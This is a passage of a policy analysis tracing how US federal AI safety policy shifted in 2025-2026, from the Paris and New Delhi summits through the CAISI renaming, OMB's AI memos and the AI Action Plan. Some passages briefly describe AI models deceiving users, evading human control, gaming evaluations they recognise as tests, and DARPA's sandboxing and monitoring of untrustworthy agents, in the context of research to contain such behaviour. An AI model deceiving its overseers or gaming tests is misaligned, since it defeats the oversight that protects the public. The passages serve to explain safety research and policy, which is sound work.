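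CSIS found few concrete actions in the declaration beyond a platform for public-interest AI, more work on AI's environmental impact, and a network of observatories to study AI's effect on jobs. The declaration did not require signatories to test or regulate models, so governments did not avoid any such duty by refusing to sign.

The United States "declined to set out its reasons", according to the Law Gazette, a British legal magazine. CSIS wrote that American officials had reportedly objected to the emphasis on multilateralism and to the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, treats the diversity explanation as widespread speculation. Neither CSIS nor RUSI mentions an American objection to the word "safe".

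A spokesperson quoted in the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* said that the British government agreed with much of the declaration but did not sign because the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not adequately address "harder questions around national security". Downing Street denied following Washington, saying "This isn't about the US". Britain did sign agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the summit.

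Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, was not convinced by this explanation and told the BBC that it was hard to pinpoint what the government disagreed with. The trade body UKAI welcomed the refusal, partly because it kept open the chance to work closely with American partners. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* offers a more generous reading, that the refusal might show Britain was willing to defend the legacy of Bletchley.

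That reading is at least possible, because some safety advocates also opposed the declaration. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, had urged countries not to sign because it found the text too vague. The United States did not explain why it didn't sign, so its missing signature reveals little about its view of safety.

### Supporters and critics

The free-market R Street Institute praised the speech the same day in *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*. It described the speech as the end of a "rapid one-month course-correction" that had begun with the repeal of Biden's order. The institute argued that heavy regulation of American companies would hurt Europe too, because autocratic governments would fill the gap those companies left. It also saw Vance's offer of partnership as an opportunity for Europe.

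Michael Richards (2025) of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby, welcomed a "much-needed paradigm shift" and applied the argument to the United States. He warned that Colorado, Texas, California and Virginia were considering laws like Europe's, and he wanted Congress to adopt a single national strategy "focused on opportunity". He also cited Britain's decision, days after the summit, to rename its AI Safety Institute as evidence that other countries were changing how they discussed AI.

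R Street and the Chamber both quoted Vance's warning about excessive regulation. Neither mentioned that he had said safety concerns would remain, and Richards also left out his attack on incumbents.

Most of the critics were unhappy with the summit as a whole, not just the speech. Anthropic called the meeting a "missed opportunity". It first demanded that democracies stay ahead in AI, which Vance could have endorsed. But it also wanted governments to address weapons made with AI's help and systems that act dangerously on their own. It cited its own research showing that models can deceive their users if developers do not train them very carefully. It expected systems comparable to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" possibly by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030.

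Researchers disagreed about what the declaration lacked. In *'Devoid of any meaning'* (Davies 2025), a Euronews article, the physicist Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute called for action to keep AI "secure, controllable, and beneficial". David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI research, complained in the same article that the declaration neglected existing harms and the inequalities between large technology companies and smaller countries. In *Expert Comment*, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green of Oxford regretted the lack of progress on global governance but welcomed the declaration's move away from the "AI safety" framing.

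Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, spoke immediately after Vance, who left without hearing her. She began by calling the meeting "the third Summit on AI safety", although it had a new name. In *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit* (2025), she said that AI "has to be safe" and that safety is "in the interest of business". She defended the AI Act as a single set of rules in place of 27 national ones. Richards also argued for a single national approach in America, though he hoped for far fewer rules.

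Von der Leyen also promised to cut red tape and announced €50 billion to bring an AI investment programme to €200 billion. Macron similarly told the summit that "we need these rules for AI to move forward" while promising to simplify them. The Europeans were closer to Vance on investment and bureaucracy than his early exit suggested. They differed mainly over whether safety rules would help companies by making the public trust AI.

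### New Delhi, February 2026

India hosted the next summit, the AI Impact Summit, a year later. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, led the American delegation. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) recalled that Vance had tried to move the conversation "from safety to opportunity". Kratsios approved of the summits' changing names but suspected that the changes were largely "cosmetic", because international forums such as the UN's dialogue on AI governance still had an "atmosphere of fear".

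He repeated Vance's claim that a focus on safety "entrenches incumbents" and added that it shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. He went further than Vance on censorship and control, saying that officials acting "in the name of safety" increase the danger of tyranny. He also said, "We totally reject global governance of AI."

Yet Kratsios also called frameworks that safeguard the public interest, including regulatory ones, "necessary to earn the public's trust in AI". Von der Leyen had made much the same argument in Paris. Kratsios wanted Congress to protect children, workers, families and intellectual property and to prevent censorship. He preferred rules written for particular sectors and uses. He did not mention weapons or loss of control.

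He spent much of his speech promoting American technology, saying that countries could achieve "AI sovereignty" by building on American chips and models while keeping their data at home. *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes this as a move from diplomacy to industrial policy and commercial partnerships. The package still included some technical work on security. According to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026), NIST would help develop "interoperable and secure standards" for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf.

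This time the United States signed, as did China, Russia and Britain. *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), published by the Embassy of India, Belgrade, lists 89 endorsers and does not contain the word "safety". The Paris formula "safe, secure and trustworthy" has become "secure, trustworthy and robust". The text endorses "industry-led voluntary measures" and repeatedly describes its initiatives as voluntary or non-binding.

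Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) suggests that Washington may be willing to cooperate internationally as long as nothing is binding. That fits Kratsios's speech, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because the Paris declaration was not binding either. The references to inclusivity and diversity that had reportedly bothered American officials in Paris were also gone, and the passage on AI's use of natural resources dealt with energy efficiency. The administration never explained its refusal in Paris, so it is hard to know which of these changes mattered most, or whether dropping "safe" mattered at all.

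## Taking "safety" out of agency guidance and out of the AI Safety Institute's name

In Paris, Vance said he had not come to talk about AI safety. Over the next four months, officials in Washington revised working documents to match his position. They began with a research agreement in March 2025 and renamed the AI Safety Institute in June. Between those two changes, the budget office replaced Biden's rules for the government's own AI, though it kept more of the old language than NIST did.

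### New instructions for NIST's research partners

In early March 2025, NIST sent a revised research agreement to the AI Safety Institute's consortium, a group of companies, universities and other organisations that advised the institute on how to measure AI. Wired revealed the changes that month in an article that EMEA Tribune reprinted as *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove 'Ideological Bias'*. NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected members to bring. It had also removed references to tools for authenticating content, tracking its origin and labelling synthetic material.

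The new agreement asked scientists to prioritize "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness". Fast Feed's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove 'Ideological Bias'*, a short summary of the article, says that NIST also put new emphasis on "putting America first".

NIST took most of this language from Trump's order of 23 January. That order did not define ideological bias, so it gave the scientists no way to measure the bias they were supposed to reduce.

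Biometric Update, a trade publication, reported that NIST had told scientists to remove all references to the three terms from their objectives. Wired reported more narrowly that NIST no longer listed them among the skills it expected of members. By that account, a university could still study AI safety. The deleted work on authenticating content is a more definite loss, because it had been one of the institute's original tasks and is useful against fraud and faked videos, whatever one thinks of the word "safety".

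It is hard to know how much the agreement changed in practice. FedScoop reported that the consortium's activities since its launch in 2024 were unclear. NIST renamed the consortium in May 2026 and said it would now focus on "AI innovation and adoption", with six task groups on measuring and evaluating AI. NIST also said the change would help carry out Trump's action plan (The National, 2026).

### From "safety-impacting" and "rights-impacting" to "high-impact"

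On 3 April 2025, ten days after the deadline in Trump's January order, the budget office's director, Russell Vought, replaced Biden's two memoranda on how the government uses and buys AI. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought 2025), known as M-25-21, sets the rules for using AI, and *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought 2025), known as M-25-22, sets the rules for buying it. Both exclude national security systems, and neither regulates private companies' own use of AI.

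Vought began M-25-21 with Trump's goal of "global AI dominance" and told agencies to take a "forward-leaning and pro-innovation approach". In *White House Releases New Policies on Federal Agency AI Use and Procurement* (2025), Greg Barbaccia of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer blamed slow adoption largely on "unnecessary bureaucracy" and outdated buying procedures.

But Vought also told agencies to favour AI that is "safe, secure, and resilient", a phrase from Trump's 2020 order. He used "responsible" repeatedly and kept "fairness" in his definition of risk, a month after NIST deleted "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from its agreement. So the administration does not seem to have had a single list of forbidden words.

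In *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young 2024), Biden's budget director, Shalanda Young, had defined the risks of AI as those related to "efficacy, safety, equity, fairness, transparency, accountability, appropriateness, or lawfulness". Vought used the same list, including "safety", but removed "equity".

Young had sorted risky uses of AI into two overlapping categories. "Safety-impacting" AI could significantly affect human life or well-being, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets. "Rights-impacting" AI served as a principal basis for decisions that significantly affected a particular person's or organisation's civil rights, equal opportunities or access to critical services. Both needed the same basic safeguards, and rights-impacting AI needed several more.

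Vought merged the two into "high-impact AI", meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect rights, access to services, health and safety, infrastructure or strategic assets. He left out the environment and no longer named voting infrastructure.

Both directors also listed uses that agencies should presume to be risky. Young's lists had 28 entries, with medical uses appearing twice. Vought's list has 15, partly because he combined some entries. He dropped those on industrial emissions, emotion detection and child custody recommendations, though such uses could still meet his general definition.

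The table compares the safeguards that the two directors required for risky uses.

| Safeguard | March 2024 | April 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | Required; agencies should not use AI whose benefits do not meaningfully outweigh its risks | Required; an official must sign to accept the risk | Kept, with a weaker test |
| Testing before use | Must show that the AI will bring its expected benefits and that the agency has sufficiently reduced the risks | Required, along with a plan to reduce risks | Kept, with a weaker test |
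| Review by someone who did not build the system | Required | Required | Kept |
| Staff training and human oversight | Required | Required | Kept |
| Monitoring | Continuous, with a human review at least once a year | Continuous, with "periodic" human review | Softened |
| Human review and appeal | For rights-impacting AI, where practicable | For all high-impact AI, when appropriate | Kept and extended |
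| Protection against discrimination | Compare performance across demographic groups, look for proxies for traits such as race, and correct harmful disparities | Plan for possible unlawful discrimination and monitor for breaches of civil-rights law | Softened |
| Public consultation | Consult affected communities, for rights-impacting AI | Let users and the public send feedback, where appropriate | Softened |
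| Notice | Tell people when they are dealing with AI, and when it leads to a decision against them | No general requirement | Dropped |
| Opting out | Offer a human alternative to rights-impacting AI, where practicable | No general requirement | Dropped |

Vought mostly kept the safeguards that help an agency find out whether its AI system works. He removed more of the protections for people affected by the system, including their right to know that an agency was using AI on them.

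Agencies must still stop using a high-impact system that does not meet the requirements, but Vought moved the deadline to 3 April 2026. Young's deadline had been 1 December 2024, with extensions of up to a year. Vought also made it easier to decide that a listed use is not high-impact. Under Young, only an agency's chief AI officer could make that decision, after a documented risk assessment. Vought let another "appropriate" official make it by notifying the chief AI officer in writing.

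The rules on waivers hardly changed. A chief AI officer can still waive a safeguard if following it would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would create an "unacceptable impediment" to critical operations. The officer cannot delegate the decision and has to report it to the budget office within 30 days.

A Brookings analysis stressed the continuity between the two administrations. Vought kept the agencies' AI governance boards, their public inventories of AI uses, and their chief AI officers, whom at least 57 agencies had appointed by July 2024. A White House fact sheet quoted by MeriTalk described the officers' new role as "change agents and AI advocates, rather than overseeing layers of bureaucracy". This was a change of emphasis, since Vought still made the officers responsible for managing risk and Young had already told them to promote innovation.

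The continuity is probably due partly to Congress. The AI in Government Act of 2020, which Trump could not revoke, required the budget office to issue guidance of this kind. Vought cited that law when he told agencies to protect privacy and civil rights and to mitigate unlawful discrimination.

### One benefits decision under both sets of rules

Suppose an agency uses a model to check whether people still qualify for a disability payment, and the model recommends ending one woman's payments.

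Under Young's rules, this use is presumed to be rights-impacting. Before using the model, the agency has to assess its likely effects, test it in realistic conditions and have someone who did not build it review the results. The agency also has to consult people who receive the payment and check whether the model makes more mistakes about, say, older people or members of one racial group.

When the woman deals with the agency, it has to tell her that it is using AI. She can ask for a human to handle her case instead, if that is practicable. If the agency relies on the model to stop her payments, it has to tell her, give her a way to contact the agency, and explain any right of appeal.

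Vought's list of presumed high-impact uses also includes decisions about "continued eligibility for ongoing benefits", but only where AI is a principal basis for the decision. The agency might argue that a caseworker makes the decision and that the model's score is one of several pieces of evidence. Young's presumption was harder to avoid because it covered any model that would "significantly influence" the outcome. The chief AI officer could then decide, however, that the model did not meet the full definition.

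If the agency accepts that its model is high-impact, it still has to assess, test, review and monitor it. The woman should still get a human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate. But the agency no longer has to compare the model's mistakes across groups, offer her a human alternative at the start or tell her a model was involved. Other laws may entitle her to an explanation of the decision and an appeal, but she will find it harder to challenge a faulty model if she doesn't know the agency used one.

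The agency could also begin with a pilot. Vought exempted pilots from the minimum safeguards if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer approves them, though agencies should still apply the safeguards where practicable. He also asked agencies to give people notice of pilots and let them opt in or out "when possible", so the woman might learn more about the model during the pilot than after the agency adopted it for everyone.

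### Buying AI

In M-25-22, Vought made it policy to "buy American" and maximise the use of AI developed and produced in the United States. He also required contracts to let agencies test systems regularly. For independent tests, an agency must choose its own data, which the seller should not be able to see. Sellers may not use non-public government data to train their commercial models without the agency's explicit consent. Contracts for high-impact systems must ensure that agencies can meet the safeguards in M-25-21.

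Both of Vought's memoranda omit some of Young's advice on buying AI. She had encouraged agencies to ask sellers of generative AI for the results of tests for discriminatory, misleading or deceptive outputs, and for ways to label AI-generated content. She had also wanted agencies to consider the carbon emissions of AI services that need a lot of computing power. As at NIST, labelling disappeared along with the equity and climate provisions, although it has little to do with either.

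### The AI Safety Institute becomes CAISI

The AI Safety Institute was in trouble months before it was renamed. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, announced in February 2025 that she would step down, and none of its staff were due to attend the Paris summit with Vance, according to NBC News' *Trump administration cuts 'Safety' from AI Safety Institute*. NIST's employees were also expecting layoffs. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Axios (2025) that losing so many technical staff would "gravely undermine our ability to ensure America leads in AI".

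Howard Lutnick, the incoming Commerce Secretary, had seemed likely to protect the institute. At his confirmation hearing, he praised NIST's scientists and their understanding of AI (Fortune, 2025).

On 3 June, Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards".

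He did not say which standards he meant. The institute's guidance and testing were voluntary, so it could not censor or regulate anyone. He also called national security a pretext, which is strange because he made it the main subject of the centre's testing in the same statement.

The new mandate overlaps heavily with the old one:

| Area | AI Safety Institute | CAISI, from June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
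| Testing | Evaluate the most advanced models | Lead unclassified evaluations of national security risks |
| Standards | Develop standards for testing models and authenticating AI-generated content | Develop guidelines for measuring and improving AI security; help industry develop voluntary standards |
| Companies | Act as the government's main contact on AI; make voluntary testing agreements | Act as industry's main contact for testing and research; make voluntary testing agreements |
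| Other agencies | Run a taskforce with defence, energy, homeland security, intelligence and health agencies | Coordinate with defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies and the White House science office |
| Abroad | Help build an international network of AI safety institutes | Resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments; help ensure "US dominance" of AI standards |

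The centre's international work changed most, from cooperating with other countries' institutes to defending American companies against foreign rules. The Department of Commerce told the centre to concentrate its testing on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", which were already among the main subjects of testing under Biden. The centre also had to assess adversaries' AI, in practice mainly Chinese models, for capabilities, security flaws and hidden backdoors.

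The examples of demonstrable risks include neither discrimination nor loss of control. The words "such as" leave officials some room to study loss of control, but "demonstrable" could discourage such work, because much of the concern is about what more capable systems might do in future. A cautious official would find it easier to justify another test of hacking skills.

Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported that the centre would focus more on the potential of commercial AI while still evaluating safety and vulnerabilities. The institute had signed voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI under Biden, and Lutnick told the centre to establish voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators also. By late 2026 the centre had a role in testing frontier models before their release.

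Observers disagreed about how much the new name mattered. In an opinion piece, Carvao (2025) called the change a pivot from "long-term risk mitigation and public accountability" towards innovation, speed and global competitiveness. Carson's organisation was less concerned. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie welcomed the "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name".

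MacKenzie's description fits the testing for weapons and cyber risks, while Carvao's fits the international work better. How well the centre could do its job depended on its staff, money and freedom to publish, as well as its name and mandate.

### Britain's "Security" Institute

Britain had renamed its own AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, days after declining to sign the Paris declaration. According to Fortune, the institute said it would no longer focus on societal issues such as bias and AI-fuelled disinformation.

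Britain and the United States both narrowed their institutes' work, moving away from social harms but still testing AI for weapons and cyberattack risks. "Security" in the British institute's new name still refers to danger, while "standards" and "innovation" in the American one do not. The British institute also kept studying how AI systems might escape human control, though "security" is an awkward name for that work. By November 2026, its annual budget was about eight times that of its American counterpart.

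### The centre in 2026

Collin Burns, who had previously worked at Anthropic, became director of CAISI in April 2026 and left within a week. Dmytro Syzov (2026), writing in Ukrainian for InternetUA, recounted that sources told The Washington Post officials had pushed Burns out because of his past work at Anthropic, during the administration's dispute with the company.

His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, took over as acting head, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026). Some press coverage still used the word "safety" for the agency, as in Stanciuc's (2026) headline, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*.

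On 29 September, Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced. By mid-October the centre had its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which moved "Innovation" ahead of "Standards".

Control of the centre was also moving to the White House. In about April, Lutnick had invited Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to help manage it. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the two men. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) attributed both details to the news website The Information. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce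 Department had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to where the White House made decisions about AI.

The Associated Press gave a bleaker account on 8 November in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (ABC News, 2026). Two former officials said the administration had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. The centre still had no permanent director, had stopped publishing its research and received only $10 million a year. OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

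Critics of the new arrangement feared that the White House might change or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to Trump could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. The White House did not answer the news agency's specific questions about the centre.

The centre never had a firm guarantee of independence. The AP called it an independent division of the Commerce Department, but that department had always been run by a political appointee. Moving the centre's officials to the White House brings them somewhat closer to the president. The end of publication has a clearer effect, because outsiders cannot see the tests and the centre's reports were one of the few ways for the public to learn what the government had found. Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped.

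## July 2025: where the AI Action Plan put each safety concern

On 23 July 2025 the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which Trump had commissioned in January. The plan runs to 23 pages and makes about a hundred recommendations to federal agencies. It uses the word "safety" only once, in "safety-critical". It still covers most of the dangers that Biden had grouped under that word, but under other headings, and often with a different agency in charge and a different reason for acting.

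### A race for global dominance

Three of Trump's advisers signed the plan: Michael Kratsios, his science adviser; David Sacks, his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency; and Marco Rubio, the Secretary of State and acting National Security Advisor. They opened by saying that the United States "is in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI and had to win this race as it had won the space race.

Trump's January order had not explained what dominance meant. His advisers came closer, writing that whoever has the largest "AI ecosystem" will set the world's standards and gain economically and militarily. By that measure, dominance depends on how much AI American companies build and how many countries use it. The goal of the space race was to land on the Moon, but the plan describes no point at which the United States would have won the AI race. The administration's AI website, *President Trump's AI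 Strategy and Action Plan*, still opened with the race in October 2026.

The plan has three parts, which the White House calls pillars:

1. "Accelerate AI Innovation" covers deregulation, open models, and the use of AI in industry, government and the armed forces. It also has sections on research into reliability, on testing and on deepfakes.
2. "Build American AI Infrastructure" covers data centres, electricity, chips and training for workers, along with cybersecurity and planning for AI failures.
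3. "Lead in International AI Diplomacy and Security" covers exports, export controls and influence in international bodies. Its last two sections deal with dangerous capabilities in frontier models and with biosecurity.

The advisers also listed three principles that apply to every pillar: American workers should benefit from AI, AI systems should be free from ideological bias, and the government should stop "malicious actors" from misusing or stealing American technology and watch for "emerging and unforeseen risks". The reference to unforeseen risks is the plan's broadest statement about danger. It could cover a system that escapes its operators' control, though the advisers did not mention that possibility.

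The AI Action Plan called Biden's actions on AI "dangerous" and repeated Vance's argument from Paris that heavy regulation would protect incumbents. Its specific complaint about Biden's order was milder. It said the order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime", which suggests that the regime had not yet arrived.

The plan consists of recommendations, so agencies need separate legal authority to impose anything on a company. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), from a Georgetown University database of AI policies, classifies the plan as applying mainly to government and not to the private sector.

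### Where each concern went

The table shows what the plan did with each concern from Biden's order. "Moved" means the plan places the concern elsewhere and gives a new justification for it. "Narrowed" means the plan covers less of the concern or places lighter demands on companies. "Dropped" means no agency is responsible for it.

| Concern | Biden's approach | Action Plan | Lead agency | Who has a duty | Change |
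|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control and unreliable models | Companies report any tests for self-replication | Research on interpretability, control and robustness | Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency | Government | Moved to defence research |
| Methods of testing | NIST writes guidelines and benchmarks | An "evaluations ecosystem" | NIST, including CAISI | Government | Kept, with more stress on performance |
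| Cyberattacks and weapons | Companies report test results | Government tests frontier models with their developers | CAISI | Government; companies can volunteer | Narrowed |
| Theft of models | Companies report how they guard model weights | Government helps developers protect their systems | Defense, Homeland Security and CAISI | Government | Narrowed |
| Dangerous DNA orders | Screening as a condition of life-science funding | Screening as a condition of all federal science funding, with enforcement | None named for the requirement | Institutions with federal research money | Widened |
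| System failures | Tracking of clinical errors; reviews of infrastructure | Secure design and incident response | Defense, Homeland Security, NIST and the intelligence director's office | Government | Moved to cybersecurity |
| Deepfakes | Standards for authenticating AI-generated content | Evidence standards for courts | Justice Department and NIST | Government | Narrowed |
| Discrimination | A section on civil rights, with tasks for agencies | Removal of diversity, equity and inclusion from NIST's risk framework | NIST, for the removal | Nobody | Dropped |
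| Misinformation | Covered in NIST's voluntary risk framework | Removal from that framework | NIST, for the removal | Nobody | Dropped |

### Loss of control as a problem for the armed forces

The plan's section on unpredictable models calls for "breakthroughs" in interpretability (trying to work out why a model behaves as it does), control (getting a system to do what its operators intend), and adversarial robustness (resisting inputs designed to mislead the system).

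The White House justified the research by its value to defence. Engineers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, so they struggle to predict what it will do next. This unpredictability makes advanced AI hard to use in defence and other work "where lives are at stake". Understanding models better would let the United States use AI to its "fullest potential" in national security.

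Biden's order had described a model that evades human control through deception, whereas the Action Plan describes one that a commander cannot rely on. The same research can help with both problems, because a tool that reveals why a model chose a target might also reveal that the model is misleading its operators. But the White House treated unreliability mainly as an obstacle to using AI, and never suggested holding a system back until researchers understand it better. Two pages later, it told the armed forces to "aggressively adopt" AI while keeping it secure and reliable.

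Breaking Defense, a trade publication, wrote that generative AI's unpredictability arguably makes it hard to trust even when the stakes are lower, and cited a recent Marine Corps field manual that warns about the problem.

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) has since started the programme with CAISI and the National Science Foundation. In January 2026 the three held a workshop with eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies. That summer they issued a guide for university researchers, DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), which offers successful teams access to the most advanced models and the computing power they need.

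The guide sets out five problems in AI control, one of which is preventing failures of intent. A developer may train a system on a goal that does not quite capture what people want, or the system may learn a skill that works in training but fails badly in a new situation. DARPA wants models that recognise the limits of their competence and stop to ask a human for guidance when the stakes are high.

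Another problem is how to contain AI agents. DARPA tells researchers to assume that an agent may be untrustworthy, because its learned goals may differ from its operator's, and to build a "sandbox", a closed environment that limits what the agent can do and what information it can pass on. Checking every action would slow the agent down too much, so one suggestion is to require advance approval only for high-stakes actions and monitor the rest afterwards. DARPA also wants better tests, because capable agents can learn that they are being tested and game the test.

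The guide therefore covers loss of control in far more detail than Biden's order did, and it mentions "rogue behavior" by an AI scientist. DARPA presents all of this as a way to make "American AI dominance" secure and reliable.

DARPA argues that industry neglects these problems because solving them brings no immediate profit. This is more plausible for agents that must keep classified information separate than for interpretability, which some AI companies study themselves. The programme may produce methods that make models easier to control, but no company will have to use them.

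### Testing and the dangers of frontier models

The White House divided testing between two pillars of the plan. Under "innovation", it asked NIST, the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation to develop the science of measuring AI. NIST was to help agencies test systems for their own purposes, and CAISI was to hold at least two meetings a year on evaluation. The stated aim was to measure "reliability and performance", especially in regulated industries.

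One sentence in this section leaves some room for regulation by recommending that regulators explore, "over time", how to use evaluations when they apply existing law to AI. Elsewhere the White House blamed the slow uptake of AI in fields such as health care partly on distrust and a lack of "risk mitigation standards". Biden's Commerce Secretary had made much the same argument when she said that safety fosters innovation.

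Tests for dangerous capabilities come near the end of the plan, under "diplomacy and security". The White House warned that the most powerful systems might soon help people carry out cyberattacks or develop chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. It put CAISI in charge of testing for these dangers, working with developers and other agencies. It also wanted CAISI to check rival countries' models for backdoors and other malicious behaviour.

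The White House justified testing American models by arguing that, because America leads in AI, the risks in its models are a "preview" of what foreign adversaries will soon have. Biden's order had dealt with whether a model made it easier for non-state groups to acquire biological weapons. In practice the two approaches call for similar tests, since a model that can help a government make a pathogen can also help a terrorist. But the later argument makes it easy to forget that American models may be dangerous in the hands of their own customers.

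The larger difference is that developers of the largest models had to hand over their test results under Biden, while the plan calls for a "partnership", which a company can decline. Neither administration proposed a response to an alarming test result beyond learning more about the risk.

By late 2026 CAISI, since renamed, was testing frontier models before their release, so the government had carried out this part of the plan. Outsiders could not judge how well, because the centre said nothing about its research. The White House had also asked agencies, including CAISI, to prioritise recruiting "leading AI researchers". The reported ousting of Collin Burns the following April fits badly with that goal.

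Biden's reporting requirement had also covered the protection of model weights. The plan instead directs the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security and CAISI to help developers guard against hackers and disloyal employees. It also encourages companies to release open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The White House praised their value to start-ups and academics and for American influence abroad, and left the decision to release one "fundamentally up to the developer". The section on open models does not discuss misuse, although people with bad intentions can download them too and the developer cannot take them back.

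### Screening DNA orders

Scientists can buy custom-made DNA from commercial suppliers. A supplier can check the requested sequence against known threats and verify the customer's identity to stop someone from ordering parts of a dangerous virus. The White House wanted more of this screening because AI "could create new pathways for malicious actors" to make harmful pathogens.

Nucleic acid screening began as voluntary good practice. The federal government issued its first guidance in 2010 and revised it in 2023, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). Biden's order then led to a requirement that researchers who wanted federal life-sciences funding would have to buy from suppliers that screen, according to *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page run by ASPR, the health department's preparedness office.

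On 5 May 2025 Trump gave the White House science office 90 days to revise or replace that framework. He did so in an order called "Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research", so he evidently had no objection to the word "safety" in biology. Eleven weeks later, his advisers recommended something stronger than Biden's requirement:

- It would cover every institution that receives federal money for scientific research, and not only the life sciences.
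- The government would create ways to enforce it "rather than relying on voluntary attestation".
- Suppliers would share data on suspicious customers, so that someone whom one company turned away could not simply try the next.

This screening requirement is the plan's clearest example of a mandatory safeguard. It would bind universities and other research bodies directly, and suppliers would have to screen if they wanted those customers. It would not cover buyers who use only private money.

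The White House put its science office in charge of the data sharing but did not name an agency to write or enforce the requirement. The section's third and last recommendation, on building AI evaluations, repeats a recommendation from the section on frontier models word for word.

The deadline for a new framework passed in early August 2025. In a letter released in June 2026, Senator Jon Ossoff, a Democrat from Georgia, complained that after more than 400 days it was still unclear whether one existed, and asked the science office to answer by 17 July (Office of Senator Ossoff, 2026). Legis1 (2026), a site that covers Congress, reported that the Congressional Research Service could not establish that month whether the office had finished the work. In September, a new framework was still forthcoming, according to the ASPR page.

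The biosecurity item is the strongest in the plan as written, but it has been among the weakest in practice because Trump put the old requirement in doubt before his officials had a replacement ready. More than a year later, researchers still had no published replacement.

### Failures and secure design

The AI Action Plan treated accidents mostly as a cybersecurity problem. It called for AI in "safety-critical" and homeland security applications to be secure by design and able to detect changes in its own performance. Its two examples of attacks were data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from, and adversarial examples, which are inputs that look ordinary but cause the model to make a mistake.

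The Department of Homeland Security was to set up a centre to share information about AI security threats with the owners of power grids, water systems and other infrastructure. The Defense Department was to keep refining its "Responsible AI" frameworks, whose name the White House did not change. The Director of National Intelligence was to publish a standard on AI assurance, meaning evidence that a system works as it should.

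For failures that happen anyway, the White House asked NIST to work with industry on standards for incident response teams. It also wanted to change the government's cybersecurity playbooks to require an agency's head of information security to consult the agency's chief AI officer during an incident.

These duties fall on government. Private owners of infrastructure would get advice and warnings but would not have to act on them or report anything. The plan also has nothing like Biden's programme to track clinical errors that AI causes in hospitals. A cybersecurity team would normally look only for deliberate attacks such as poisoned data sets, although honest mistakes can also injure patients.

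Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that works with companies and civil society groups, approved of the proposals on incident response but thought the plan did less about other problems. Its examples were hallucinations, in which a model states falsehoods, and people's tendency to treat a chatbot as human, both of which can happen without an attacker.

### Deepfakes in court

The section on deepfakes is about fake evidence. The White House worried that AI-generated recordings and pictures could "deny justice to both plaintiffs and defendants". It suggested that NIST consider turning one of its deepfake-detection research projects into a formal guideline with a voluntary benchmark. The Justice Department was to advise agencies that hold hearings to explore a new standard for suspect evidence. The department was also to comment on any changes to the federal rules of evidence.

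Courts need a way to deal with forged recordings, but most people who encounter a deepfake, such as a relative's cloned voice asking for money, never bring it before a judge. The plan does not revive Biden's broader work on authenticating and labelling AI-generated content.

Before the plan came out, Trump had signed one law on deepfakes, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with nonconsensual sexual deepfakes. Because it is a statute, it is more durable than anything in the plan. The White House presented the plan's proposals on evidence as an addition to the act.

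### Discrimination, misinformation and NIST's risk framework

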